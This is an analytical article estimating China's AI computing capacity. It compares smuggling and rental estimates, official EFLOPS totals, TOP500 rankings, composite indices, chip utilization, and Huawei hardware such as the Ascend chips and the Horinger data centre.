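Publicly alleged smuggling cases total nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and two cases account for about 90% of that. Most have not been proved in court. Epoch AI lowers the total to account for false or overstated allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected cases. Its central assumption is that about 25% of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This is reasonable, but no one has measured the detection rate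 for AI chips, and it affects the final estimate more than any other factor.

Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's (466,000 against 378,000), but its estimate in H100e is about 47% higher (660,000 against 452,000). Half of the gap in H100e comes from the different mixes of chips they assumed. Epoch AI assumed that roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were of the B200's generation, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The ranges overlap so much that the two estimates do not contradict each other.

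Nanos, Patel and Sherman state in *No Red Flags* (SemiAnalysis, December 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Epoch AI gives 864 H100e per megawatt for a large American data centre with recent Nvidia chips, and its power figures for the H100 imply about 680. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would be 1.0 to 1.3 million H100e. This is higher than Epoch AI's own estimate, which is a year older, but within its range. The result would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts include cooling and other overheads.

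Even the high estimates would leave China far behind. At 1.6 million H100e, smuggled chips would make up most of the compute in China but only about 8% of the world total.

### Compute rented abroad

Rented compute is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. The estimate starts with data centres abroad that Chinese companies have built or use, chiefly a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk added ranges for Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia and for smaller rentals elsewhere, then multiplied the total to allow for deals it had not found. The four largest American cloud providers would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese companies.

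*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives another estimate, between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, and the width of that range shows how uncertain the amount is. The upper end is extremely uncertain because it depends on how much compute is left over after American AI companies have rented theirs. If press reports are accurate, a figure near 670,000 is likely, according to the article. That is within ChinaTalk's range and about a third below its median.

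Distance doesn't seem to prevent Chinese developers from using this compute for large training runs. The chips in a training run must exchange data with each other very quickly, and chips in one Malaysian building can do that however far away the engineers are. A reader made this objection after ChinaTalk argued that latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, probably ruled out such runs. The reader thought that rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad were the bigger obstacle. Renting also carries a risk that buying doesn't, because the provider can end the contract or a government can forbid it, though American rules generally allowed such rentals in early 2026.

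### Working back from demand

Instead of counting chips, one can estimate how much work Chinese AI does and calculate how many chips that work needs. The demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which Nick Corvino wrote separately from the supply count, does this in five steps:

1. Serving users, businesses, recommendation systems, surveillance and everything else takes 237,000 H100e running around the clock.
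2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so inference needs about 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip works about 2,336 hours a year, which means another 128,000 H100e.
4. Together that makes about 558,000 H100e, the minimum China must have.
5. Only about 20% of all the chips that China has bought are in operation at any moment, so the total is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or 2.8 million.

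This matches the supply count almost exactly, and the two authors did not compare results until both had finished. The match does not confirm the estimate, though, because the last step multiplies by five, based on a 20% figure that Corvino took from conversations and from the range others commonly propose. Using 10% instead would give 5.6 million, and using 30% would give 1.9 million.

Dividing the 558,000 by 20% seems to count some idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes an allowance for them. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips in use at a given moment, so the number to divide should be the chips in use, which are 237,000 for inference and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. That gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published total.

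The workload figures also have problems. For the largest inference item, 50,000 H100e for business customers, Corvino estimated American demand, mostly from an OpenAI report on its own customers, and assumed that China had 40% as much. The number he says he trusts least is a further 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses. A more solid result is that about 300 million people who send a few short queries a day need only about 1,000 H100e between them, so counts of AI users are a poor guide to a country's need for chips.

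A ChinaTalk reader raised a harder problem. The Chinese government had announced that models in the country process 140 trillion tokens a day, which the reader calculated would take 7.3 million H100e. That result follows from Corvino's own rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. At that rate, his 237,000 H100e would handle only about 4.5 trillion tokens a day, or 3% of the official figure. The rate, about 220 tokens a second, is probably much too low, because a chip that serves many users at once with an efficient model can process far more. The official count may also include kinds of processing that take less compute. Either way, the demand estimate is too uncertain to confirm the supply count, and their match at 2.8 million looks like a coincidence.

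ChinaTalk expected its estimate to be right within an order of magnitude, but not much more precise. Soon afterwards, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* put the total at roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million.

### Location, ownership and access

A chip can be in Malaysia, belong to an American company and work for a Chinese one. Whether it counts as Malaysian, American or Chinese compute depends on the question, and the estimates answer different ones:

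| Method | What it measures | US share | China's share | Period | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters | Location | 75% | 15% | Early 2025 | 80–90% of the world's capacity |
| Chip sales | Ownership | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Smuggled chips, rented compute, smaller Chinese chip makers |
| Customs and production | Location | 72% | About 10% | 2022 to 2026 | Chips with misleading declarations |
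| ChinaTalk's supply count | Access | No estimate | About 14% | Early 2026 | Broken chips, the smallest Chinese chip makers |

ChinaTalk's share is its 2.8 million H100e divided by Epoch AI's world estimate of roughly 20 million. It is not comparable with the other shares because it includes rented chips, which also count as compute for the country that hosts them and the company that owns them. If every country measured access this way, the shares would add up to more than 100%.

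Ownership figures can also understate how much compute a developer uses. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI developers, own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI assigns those chips to the cloud companies, so two of the world's largest users of AI compute barely appear in an ownership table. Epoch AI therefore tracks use separately in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The ownership figures likewise omit a Chinese developer that rents chips in Johor.

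Epoch AI's ownership figure is 5% of the world total and the customs-based share is 10%, mostly because the ownership figure omits smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese chip makers. It corresponds to about 1.1 million H100e. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's estimate of about 200,000 for the smaller chip makers gives about 2 million, or 10% of the world total. The exact match with the customs-based share is partly accidental, since the customs data run into 2026 and may catch only some of the smuggled chips. Still, the gap between the two estimates doesn't imply that either method is badly wrong.

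The 15% from the cluster list is older, and China's share has fallen over time, according to Epoch AI. Dates matter more here than in most statistics because the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. China's official total for June 2026 converts to about 2.2 million H100e, and dividing it by the world's 20 million at the end of 2025 gives 11%. But even at the past year's slower growth of 2.6-fold, the world had about 32 million by June, which makes China's share 7%.

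A country's compute is also a poor guide to how many people use its models. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American data centres now run Chinese models for customers, and argues that America's lead in infrastructure thereby helps its Chinese competitors. No estimate of Chinese compute, including ChinaTalk's, counts that capacity.

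### Comparison with the official total

The official figure for the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS. An H100's FP16 rating without sparsity is 989 teraFLOPS, so the conversion is:

> 1,590 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

This uses 16-bit ratings where Epoch AI uses 8-bit ones, but the choice makes little difference for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

The official figure covers data centres in China, so it should be compared with ChinaTalk's count excluding compute rented abroad. That leaves legal purchases, smuggled chips and domestic production, which add up to 1.8 million H100e, and the official figure is only 12% lower.

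The agreement between ChinaTalk's estimate and the official figure is worth taking seriously. The government collects reports from data centres, while ChinaTalk used company accounts, analysts' estimates and court cases. ChinaTalk also did not start from the official figure, which a reader mentioned in the comments after the article was published. The two figures would be unlikely to agree if one were wrong by a factor of ten.

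The official total's agreement with ChinaTalk's count to within 12% is weak evidence for the estimates, partly because the two cover different chips. According to CAICT, Chinese buyers bought about 1.9 million foreign AI chips in 2024 alone, almost as many as the legal purchases ChinaTalk counts for all years together. CAICT's source must have included weaker chips that ChinaTalk ignores, and data centres may well report those too. The official total may also lack many of the smuggled chips. Leaving them out of ChinaTalk's count lowers it to about 1.4 million, which makes the official total 18% higher instead of 12% lower, and either gap would look like good agreement.

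The two counts agreed at the end of 2025 but would have matched less closely at other dates, which is another reason for doubt. In June 2025 the official total was 788 EFLOPS, or about 0.8 million H100e. By then Chinese companies had bought nearly all of the 460,000 H100e they acquired legally from abroad. Adding half of the 2025 estimates for Huawei and smuggling to the full 2024 figures gives an outside count of at least 1.2 million H100e for June, even without the smaller Chinese chip makers. The official total was at least a third lower. It then doubled in six months, while the outside count grew by half at most. Some chips may have been awaiting installation in June, and some data centres may not yet have reported.

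The comparison does help show whether the official total assumes sparsity, which the announcements leave unclear. If officials had added up ratings that assume sparsity, 1,590 EFLOPS could correspond to as few as 0.8 million H100e. That is well below the 1.15 million implied by the low ends of ChinaTalk's three ranges, and below Epoch AI's 1.1 million for legal purchases and Huawei chips alone. The official total therefore probably uses ratings without sparsity, which makes 2.2 million H100e the better conversion for June 2026.

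## Supercomputer rankings and composite indices

National totals of AI compute are recent and involve a good deal of estimation. The TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, has published measured speeds every June and November since 1993. The Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (2026) notes that people sometimes treat the list as a measure of a nation's technological prowess. However, it is a poor guide to AI capability because it ranks individual machines on a test that has little to do with AI, and it includes only machines whose owners choose to enter them.

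### What the TOP500 measures

To enter a machine, its owner runs Linpack, a program that solves a very large system of linear equations. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* sets the number of operations at about ⅔n³ for n equations, and a machine's score is that number divided by the time it takes. LineShine, the Chinese machine now at the top of the list, solved 37,647,359 equations at once, according to Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*. At its score of 2.198 EFLOPS, that took about four and a half hours:

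> ⅔ × 37,647,359³ ≈ 3.56 × 10^22 operations
>
> 3.56 × 10^22 ÷ (2.198 × 10^18 per second) ≈ 16,200 seconds

All arithmetic in the Linpack benchmark must be in FP64. The rules forbid solving the equations approximately in a lower-precision format and then refining the answer, so a chip's FP16 speed, which matters most for AI, does not affect its score. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns readers not to treat Linpack results as "measures of total system performance".

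Researchers still use the list to compare countries because few other sources have applied one test to machines worldwide for three decades. CAICT used it to estimate supercomputing power. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) adds up each country's listed speed from 1995 to 2024 and finds that countries with higher totals published more breakthrough papers combining AI with supercomputing. The paper uses separate figures on AI supercomputers to measure AI hardware.

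Voluntary entry does more damage to national comparisons than the choice of test. The number of listed machines has changed like this:

| Edition | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 227 | 118 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 162 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 |

The 2019 figures come from the technology news site CDRinfo, the June 2026 figures from the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and the latest from Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China stopped submitting new supercomputers in 2023, after years of American export controls, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). Its older entries have been dropping off the list as the entry threshold rises, so its listed total fell by nine tenths in seven years without a matching loss of machines. In late 2025 insideHPC's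 *TOP500* (2025) reported that China was known to have several machines of about one EFLOPS that were missing from the list.

Even when China took part, the number of machines on the list was misleading. In November 2019 China had almost twice as many as the United States, but American machines were larger on average and accounted for 37.8% of the list's total speed, compared with China's 31.9%.

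### LineShine

China returned to the top in June 2026, when LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place with 2.198 EFLOPS, about 80% of its theoretical peak. It was about 21% faster than El Capitan, which the American government uses for work on nuclear weapons. LineShine also came first on HPCG, a test that depends more on moving data than on arithmetic.

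LineShine's design is unusual. Most of the fastest machines pair general-purpose processors (CPUs) with separate accelerators, the kind of chip used for AI. LineShine has only CPUs, with 304 cores each and circuits for multiplying grids of numbers built into every core. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) links this design to its weaker result on HPL-MxP, a test that allows the shortcut Linpack forbids: a machine may do most of the work in shorter formats as long as the final answer is as accurate as with FP64. LineShine came fourth. These are the results, in EFLOPS, for the top five and for a much smaller machine that the Japanese company SoftBank built with Nvidia's B200 chips:

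| Machine | Country | Linpack (FP64) | HPL-MxP | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2× |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5× |
| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4× |
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6× |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9× |
| CHIE-4 (SoftBank) | Japan | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4× |

LineShine, the world's top-ranked supercomputer, is 16 times as fast as SoftBank's machine on Linpack but only 2.4 times as fast on the mixed-precision HPL-MxP benchmark. Dongarra, who introduced Linpack and co-founded the TOP500, gives LineShine's rated peak as 2.7 EFLOPS at FP64, 5.4 at FP32 and 11 at FP16. It is therefore about four times as fast at FP16 as at FP64, while an H100 is about 15 times as fast, even when using its tensor cores for both. LineShine's rated FP16 speed equals that of about 11,000 H100s,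 whereas xAI's Colossus had 200,000 AI chips in early 2025.

Experts told Reuters that LineShine was not the world's fastest computer for AI, citing its HPL-MxP result and the absence of many large AI machines from the ranking. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have built enormous machines for AI, but most such companies don't enter them. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is an exception. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation said that if these companies entered their machines, LineShine "would not crack the top five". The arithmetic supports his claim, at least for a machine as large as Colossus. About 41,000 H100s would match LineShine's FP64 peak on paper, so a cluster of 200,000 should beat it on the ranking's test unless the links between the chips are very poor.

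Observers agree less about why LineShine has no AI accelerators. Reuters reports that export controls on chip-making tools are the likely reason. Goodrich said China hoped people would ignore such details and conclude that the controls were useless. Dongarra describes the design as a deliberate choice for science that mixes simulation with AI, such as climate models in which neural networks replace some of the physics. Both explanations could be true, since engineers who can't get the best accelerators have good reason to design a machine without them. Dongarra's report omits the processor's manufacturer and manufacturing process, the details most needed to judge China's self-sufficiency in chips.

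LineShine was still first in the November 2026 TOP500 list, but its score and the entire top ten were unchanged. The second win therefore adds almost nothing to the first as evidence of China's lead in supercomputing, although People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) presents it as further evidence. Only 27 machines on the list were new, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the standstill to AI data centres, which are absorbing the new hardware. If so, the list is becoming a worse guide to the world's computing power while that power is growing fastest.

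### The claim of 6,000 times

One of the more startling claims about Chinese AI also relies on the TOP500. In April 2026, after MIIT announced 1,882 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power, the South China Morning Post reported that this was over 6,000 times the country's computing power as reflected in the TOP500. The Star reprinted the article under the headline *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. The two figures measure different things, although the division is correct and implies that China's listed machines added up to about 0.31 EFLOPS.

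One difference is that MIIT counts operations at FP16 precision and the TOP500 at FP64. The article acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable, and estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would be 120 to 230 EFLOPS at the TOP500's precision. That adjustment alone cuts the ratio from 6,000 to between 380 and 730. If all the chips were H100s, the ratio would be about 400 with tensor cores and 200 without. A smaller error comes from comparing MIIT's rated speeds with the TOP500's measured speeds, which for the fastest machines are roughly 50% to 80% of the rated speeds.

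Differences in coverage explain most of the remaining gap. MIIT's total includes data centres across the country, while the TOP500 had only the machines that Chinese owners had chosen to enter, the fastest of which ran at less than 0.1 EFLOPS. Two months later, LineShine's entry raised China's listed total to about 2.5 EFLOPS. With MIIT's June figure of 2,185 EFLOPS, the ratio is about 870, so the supposed pool of "dark" compute shrank by six sevenths relative to the list because one computing centre submitted its results.

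The United States also has far more AI compute than its TOP500 machines account for. Epoch AI's estimates of the world's AI compute and the American share of it imply that the country had roughly 14,000 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, converted at an H100's FP16 rating. American machines on the TOP500 then had at least 4.7 EFLOPS, the combined speed of the four fastest, and at most 15, the total for the whole list in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). America's AI compute was therefore about 1,000 to 3,000 times its listed total, but this gap is not generally described as a secret reserve.

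The headline's worst phrase is "current estimates", because adding up TOP500 entries was never a serious way to estimate China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's count of the chips in China is close to the official total.

### How composite indices work

A composite index tries to avoid relying on one measure by combining several into a single score. CAICT published one in 2021 alongside its estimates of China's total computing power. It ranks China's provinces, and its eight indicators show how much besides computing can go into a "computing power" index:

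| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Scale | Computing power of ordinary servers, of AI chips and of supercomputers |
| Environment | Internet bandwidth to other provinces, 5G coverage, spending on information technology |
| Application | Monthly mobile internet traffic, extent of digitalization in industry |

CAICT says it includes 5G because the networks support "edge" computing, which takes place close to users. However, a province could raise its score by building base stations without installing any AI chips.

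The index's eight indicators use different units, so CAICT first converts each province's figure to a score out of 100 by comparing it with a target for five years later. If the target for AI chips is 50 EFLOPS, a province with 10 EFLOPS gets 20 points. CAICT then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results to get one overall score. The weights are percentages calculated from experts' judgements of the indicators' relative importance, using the analytic hierarchy process.

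Experts also help set the targets, which gives them a second, less visible influence on the ranking. Doubling the target for AI chips would halve every province's score on that indicator and have the same effect on the ranking as halving the indicator's weight.

The extra indicators changed the rankings substantially in CAICT's results for 2020. Beijing came first in scale, but Guangdong came first overall. Inner Mongolia, which has cheap land and electricity and many data centres, was tenth in scale and 24th overall. That overall rank may be about right for someone choosing where to start an online business, but it is badly misleading as a guide to where the computers are.

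### How weights reverse a ranking

Take two imaginary countries. Country A has a lot of computing power and patchy networks, and Country B has the opposite:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 80 | 50 |
| Environment | 40 | 80 |
| Application | 50 | 60 |
| **Total with weights of 60%, 20% and 20%** | **66** | **58** |
| **Total with weights of 40%, 30% and 30%** | **59** | **62** |

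Only the weights change between the last two rows, not the data for either country. If environment and application share the remaining weight equally, A ranks above B only when scale gets more than about 45%. The right weight depends on what the index is for, so no measurement can settle whether 40% or 60% is correct. If the purpose is to assess capacity for training frontier models, that would justify a very high weight for AI chips and hardly any for 5G, while assessing capacity to spread AI through rural clinics might justify something closer to the reverse.

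If A had scored higher than B on all three measures, it would have ranked higher under any weights. A country's index ranking therefore deserves more trust when the country leads on most of the components than when it leads on one or two heavily weighted ones.

International indices have the same problem. IDC and Inspur released a global computing power index in 2020 with four groups of indicators, which according to CAICT covered computing power, computing efficiency, application level and infrastructure support. All but efficiency roughly match CAICT's own groups. Including efficiency is an improvement in principle, because CAICT's index counts a province's idle servers the same as its busy ones. But Inspur sells servers, so it is not a neutral judge of how much weight computing power should get.

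Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks countries on AI using groups of indicators that include infrastructure. Users can change the weights and see within a few minutes whether a country's rank depends on them, though this doesn't establish that any particular set of weights is right.

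## From rated capacity to usable compute

National totals add up rated speeds, and no developer gets the full rated speed of its chips. The number of operations that a training run obtains is:

> operations = number of chips × rated speed × fraction achieved × time

Engineers usually measure the fraction of rated capacity achieved as model FLOPs utilization (MFU). *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines this as the operations per second that go into the model's own calculations, divided by the combined peak speed of all the chips. Those operations can be estimated from the number of parameters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of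 their parameters for each token, so only those parameters count.

LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, shows how the formula works. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* gives about 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion tokens of training data, so the run needed about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or 1.0 × 10^25 operations. The company said it used 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, infers from their small memory that they were probably Huawei's Ascend 910B or something similar, and assumes an MFU of 30%. With the 910B's FP16 rating of 376 teraFLOPS, that gives:

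> 50,000 × 376 × 10^12 × 0.30 ≈ 5.6 × 10^18 useful operations per second
>
> 1.0 × 10^25 ÷ (5.6 × 10^18) ≈ 1.8 million seconds, or 21 days

MFU is usually measured while a cluster is running smoothly. Cunningham assumes that this cluster made progress only 40% to 75% of the time, which stretches the run to 28 to 52 days. Meituan says that training took "millions of accelerator-days". If it took two million, the run lasted 40 days on 50,000 chips and achieved only about 15% of their rated speed overall.

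Such losses also occur on non-Chinese hardware. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports an MFU of 21% for training on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for more than 40%.

### Memory bandwidth and the H20

A chip can only calculate with numbers it has read from memory. An H100 can do 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, but its memory delivers only about 3.3 trillion bytes per second, so the chip must do about 300 operations with each byte to stay busy. Training comes fairly close because the chip processes thousands of tokens together and uses each parameter it reads for all of them. During inference, the model writes its answer one token at a time, so the chip has to read the active parameters again for each token. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a report by Huawei's Pangu team, found in simulations that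 arithmetic usually limits training and memory usually limits inference.

Nvidia's H20, the chip it weakened for the Chinese market, shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters, all of them active, and stores each in 8 bits, so that the chip must read 50 gigabytes for every token:

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 |
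| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Most tokens per second for one user | 80 | 66 |
| Training speed, if both achieve the same fraction | 0.15 | 1 |

The H20 is about 20% faster at answering one user and almost seven times slower at training.

The H20's advantage over the H100 in inference shrinks as the number of simultaneous users grows. A chip reads the model's parameters once for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more. In this simplified example, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 users. Long conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip also has to read each user's history from memory.

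ChinaTalk's estimate that China's H20s equal 224,000 H100 equivalents would rise to about 1.8 million if it were based on memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic performance. An analyst estimating how many people these chips can serve should use a figure between the two, but that range is too wide for a precise estimate.

### Links, software and failures

The chips in a training run work on each step together and then exchange results, so a slow connection holds up all of them. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that on a cluster of 512 chips, assigning work to randomly chosen servers can make a run two to three times slower. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a run on Nvidia B200s in which the speed, presumably per chip, dropped from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second when engineers went from 16 servers to 60. Nearly four times as many chips did less than three times as much work until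 the engineers retuned the system.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them tightly. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips at full speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. A newer system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is meant to join 8,192. Epoch AI points out that distant chips in this system must share connections, so its speed will depend on how well software keeps the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published the bandwidth figures that would show how much this matters.

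Software is probably Huawei's greater weakness. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and must adapt their programs to Huawei's younger equivalent, CANN. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) needed twelve patches to Huawei's version of a common inference program to run two DeepSeek-based models on a server with 16 Ascend 910s. Yu also had to switch off two speed features that prevented correct results, and restart the service when hardware faults crashed it under load. One bug corrupted the model's output without any error message. The multimodal model eventually matched its reference scores, so the chips could run it correctly. Yu's study covers one server and demanding models, and simpler models may well cause less trouble.

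Better software can also recover a lot of unused capacity. Huawei's Pangu team raised its MFU from 18.9% on about 4,000 Ascend chips to 30.0% on about 6,000. It separated the traffic inside servers from the traffic between them, let chips calculate while data was in transit, and moved parts of the model around to even out the load. These changes let each chip process about 60% more tokens. A country that achieved the same gain across all its data centres would have over 50% more usable compute, with no change in its rated EFLOPS total.

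Hardware failures take up a larger share of a cluster's computing capacity as the cluster grows. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure about every 4.4 hours, and one of 100,000 has a failure about every 26 minutes. Each failure can stop the whole training run until engineers replace the machine and restart from the last saved copy. New hardware is less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025), an account of training on recently introduced AI chips, describes a cluster where some machines were always unavailable. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70%, but as Cunningham notes, it did not disclose the original number.

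### Chips in too many places

A hundred data centres with 1,000 H100e each add as much to a national total as one site with 100,000. They may be nearly as useful for inference, since separate machines can handle separate queries, but they are far less useful for a large training run unless a developer can link them over long distances, which is difficult.

China built many small AI data centres. Local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 in 2023 and 2024, and over 150 of these were operating by 2025, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) calculated that the chips Huawei planned to produce in 2025 could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year. They doubted that these chips would produce leading models, because dozens of developers would share them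 and use many of them for inference.

Mixing brands further reduces usable compute because chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads use different software and different links, so a developer cannot simply join them into one training cluster. Gao Linli, a senior vice-president at Moore Threads, complained that it costs developers too much to adapt to each vendor's tools, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Chips from smaller brands can still take over experiments and inference, which frees the large Huawei clusters for training.

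### What Huawei's chips deliver

Blablová and Rahman list the main specifications of the Ascend 910B and 910C and their Nvidia rivals. Lockwood, in *Ascend 910*, gives those of the newer 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the end of 2026:

| Chip | FP16 rating (teraFLOPS) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 192 | 8.0 |
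| Ascend 910B | 376 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | 547 | 144 | 4.0 |

Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, has a lower FP16 rating than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the processor because smaller ones are easier to make without defects. The 950DT reads memory 25% faster and handles FP8 directly, which the 910C cannot. A data centre that replaced its 910Cs with 950DTs would probably serve users better, but it would report 27% less computing power to MIIT.

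Independent measurements are scarce. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman take 60% of the H100's rated speed to get 593 teraFLOPS, or about 80% of the 910C's rating. But they also cite SemiAnalysis tests in which the H100 reached only 700 to 750 teraFLOPS. If DeepSeek compared the measured speeds of both chips, the 910C reached 420 to 450 teraFLOPS, which is less than 60% of its rating.

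Developers who have trained models on Ascend chips describe having to adapt a good deal. China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). Its engineers found the chip strong at matrix multiplication but weaker at other arithmetic and at moving data from memory, so they gave the model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which covers an earlier series of models, reports that the same training program gave diverging results on different hardware. The developers traced the problem to one inconsistent setting, fixed it, and then trained a model with more than a trillion parameters on 8,192 Ascend devices. On a smaller scale, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that 128 910C chips completed 800 steps of further training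 on a DeepSeek model without skipping a step.

These accounts come from organizations that succeeded, and Huawei employees co-wrote one of them. Organizations rarely publish technical reports about their failures. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia.

In a leaked talk with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly equated about 16,000 Huawei chips with 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, but puts the ratio for training frontier models at eight or ten to one.

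The training ratio looks too high. In Cunningham's main example, 50,000 Nvidia GB300s finish a run of 2.4 × 10^25 operations in five days, which requires about 1,100 trillion useful operations per second from each chip. At the Beam report's 21%, each chip would deliver about 470 trillion. A 910C that matched the Pangu team's 30% would deliver about 226 trillion, for a ratio of only two to one. That is probably too low, since the models differ and the Pangu team had tuned its system carefully, but the ratio depends heavily on the fraction of rated capacity achieved.

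Sellers' comparisons deserve less weight because a company that selects its own metrics can usually find a few on which its product wins. For example, the Chinese chip maker Iluvatar CoreX reported that its Tiangai 300 beat Nvidia's H200 on selected metrics, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026).

### Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. Outsiders know its size mainly from its cooling equipment. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) identified the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat they could remove, and used that to work out how much power the servers could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts.

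Not all of this capacity is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) counts only the three buildings that show signs of operation, such as moving fans, and multiplies their capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in the area that are occupied. That leaves 170 megawatts. From Huawei's sales and an assumed four-month delay between sale and use, it infers about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips, together equal to 81,000 H100 equivalents (90% range 36,000 to 141,000).

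Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site had about 80,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in August 2024, a size Horinger reached two years later. Horinger gets only about 480 H100e from each megawatt, a little over half of Epoch AI's figure for a large American site with recent Nvidia chips.

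To see what the campus could train, suppose that one developer had all of it for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and achieved 35% of its rated speed. Epoch AI gives that speed as 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits, so it is about half as much at 16 bits:

> 0.8 × 10^20 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 operations

Uncertainty about the number of chips alone puts the total anywhere from about 1.0 × 10^26 to 3.8 × 10^26 operations. Training in an 8-bit format could double the estimate if the chips achieved the same fraction of their rated capacity. An MFU of 30%, with the cluster making progress 60% of the time, would halve the original estimate. Colossus 2, at the same 35% of rated capacity, could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations.

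Even the low end is about ten times what LongCat-2.0 needed, so Horinger is large enough to train a much bigger model than any Chinese company is known to have trained on domestic chips. It may not be able to in practice, because the campus probably serves many customers and its working buildings stand in two separate zones. The China Telecom run used 8,192 of the 910C, which at 30% of rated capacity would perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Getting a similar fraction from 13 times as many chips would be very difficult.

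Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: another Huawei campus at Wuhu and one that the company VNET operates in Ulanqab.

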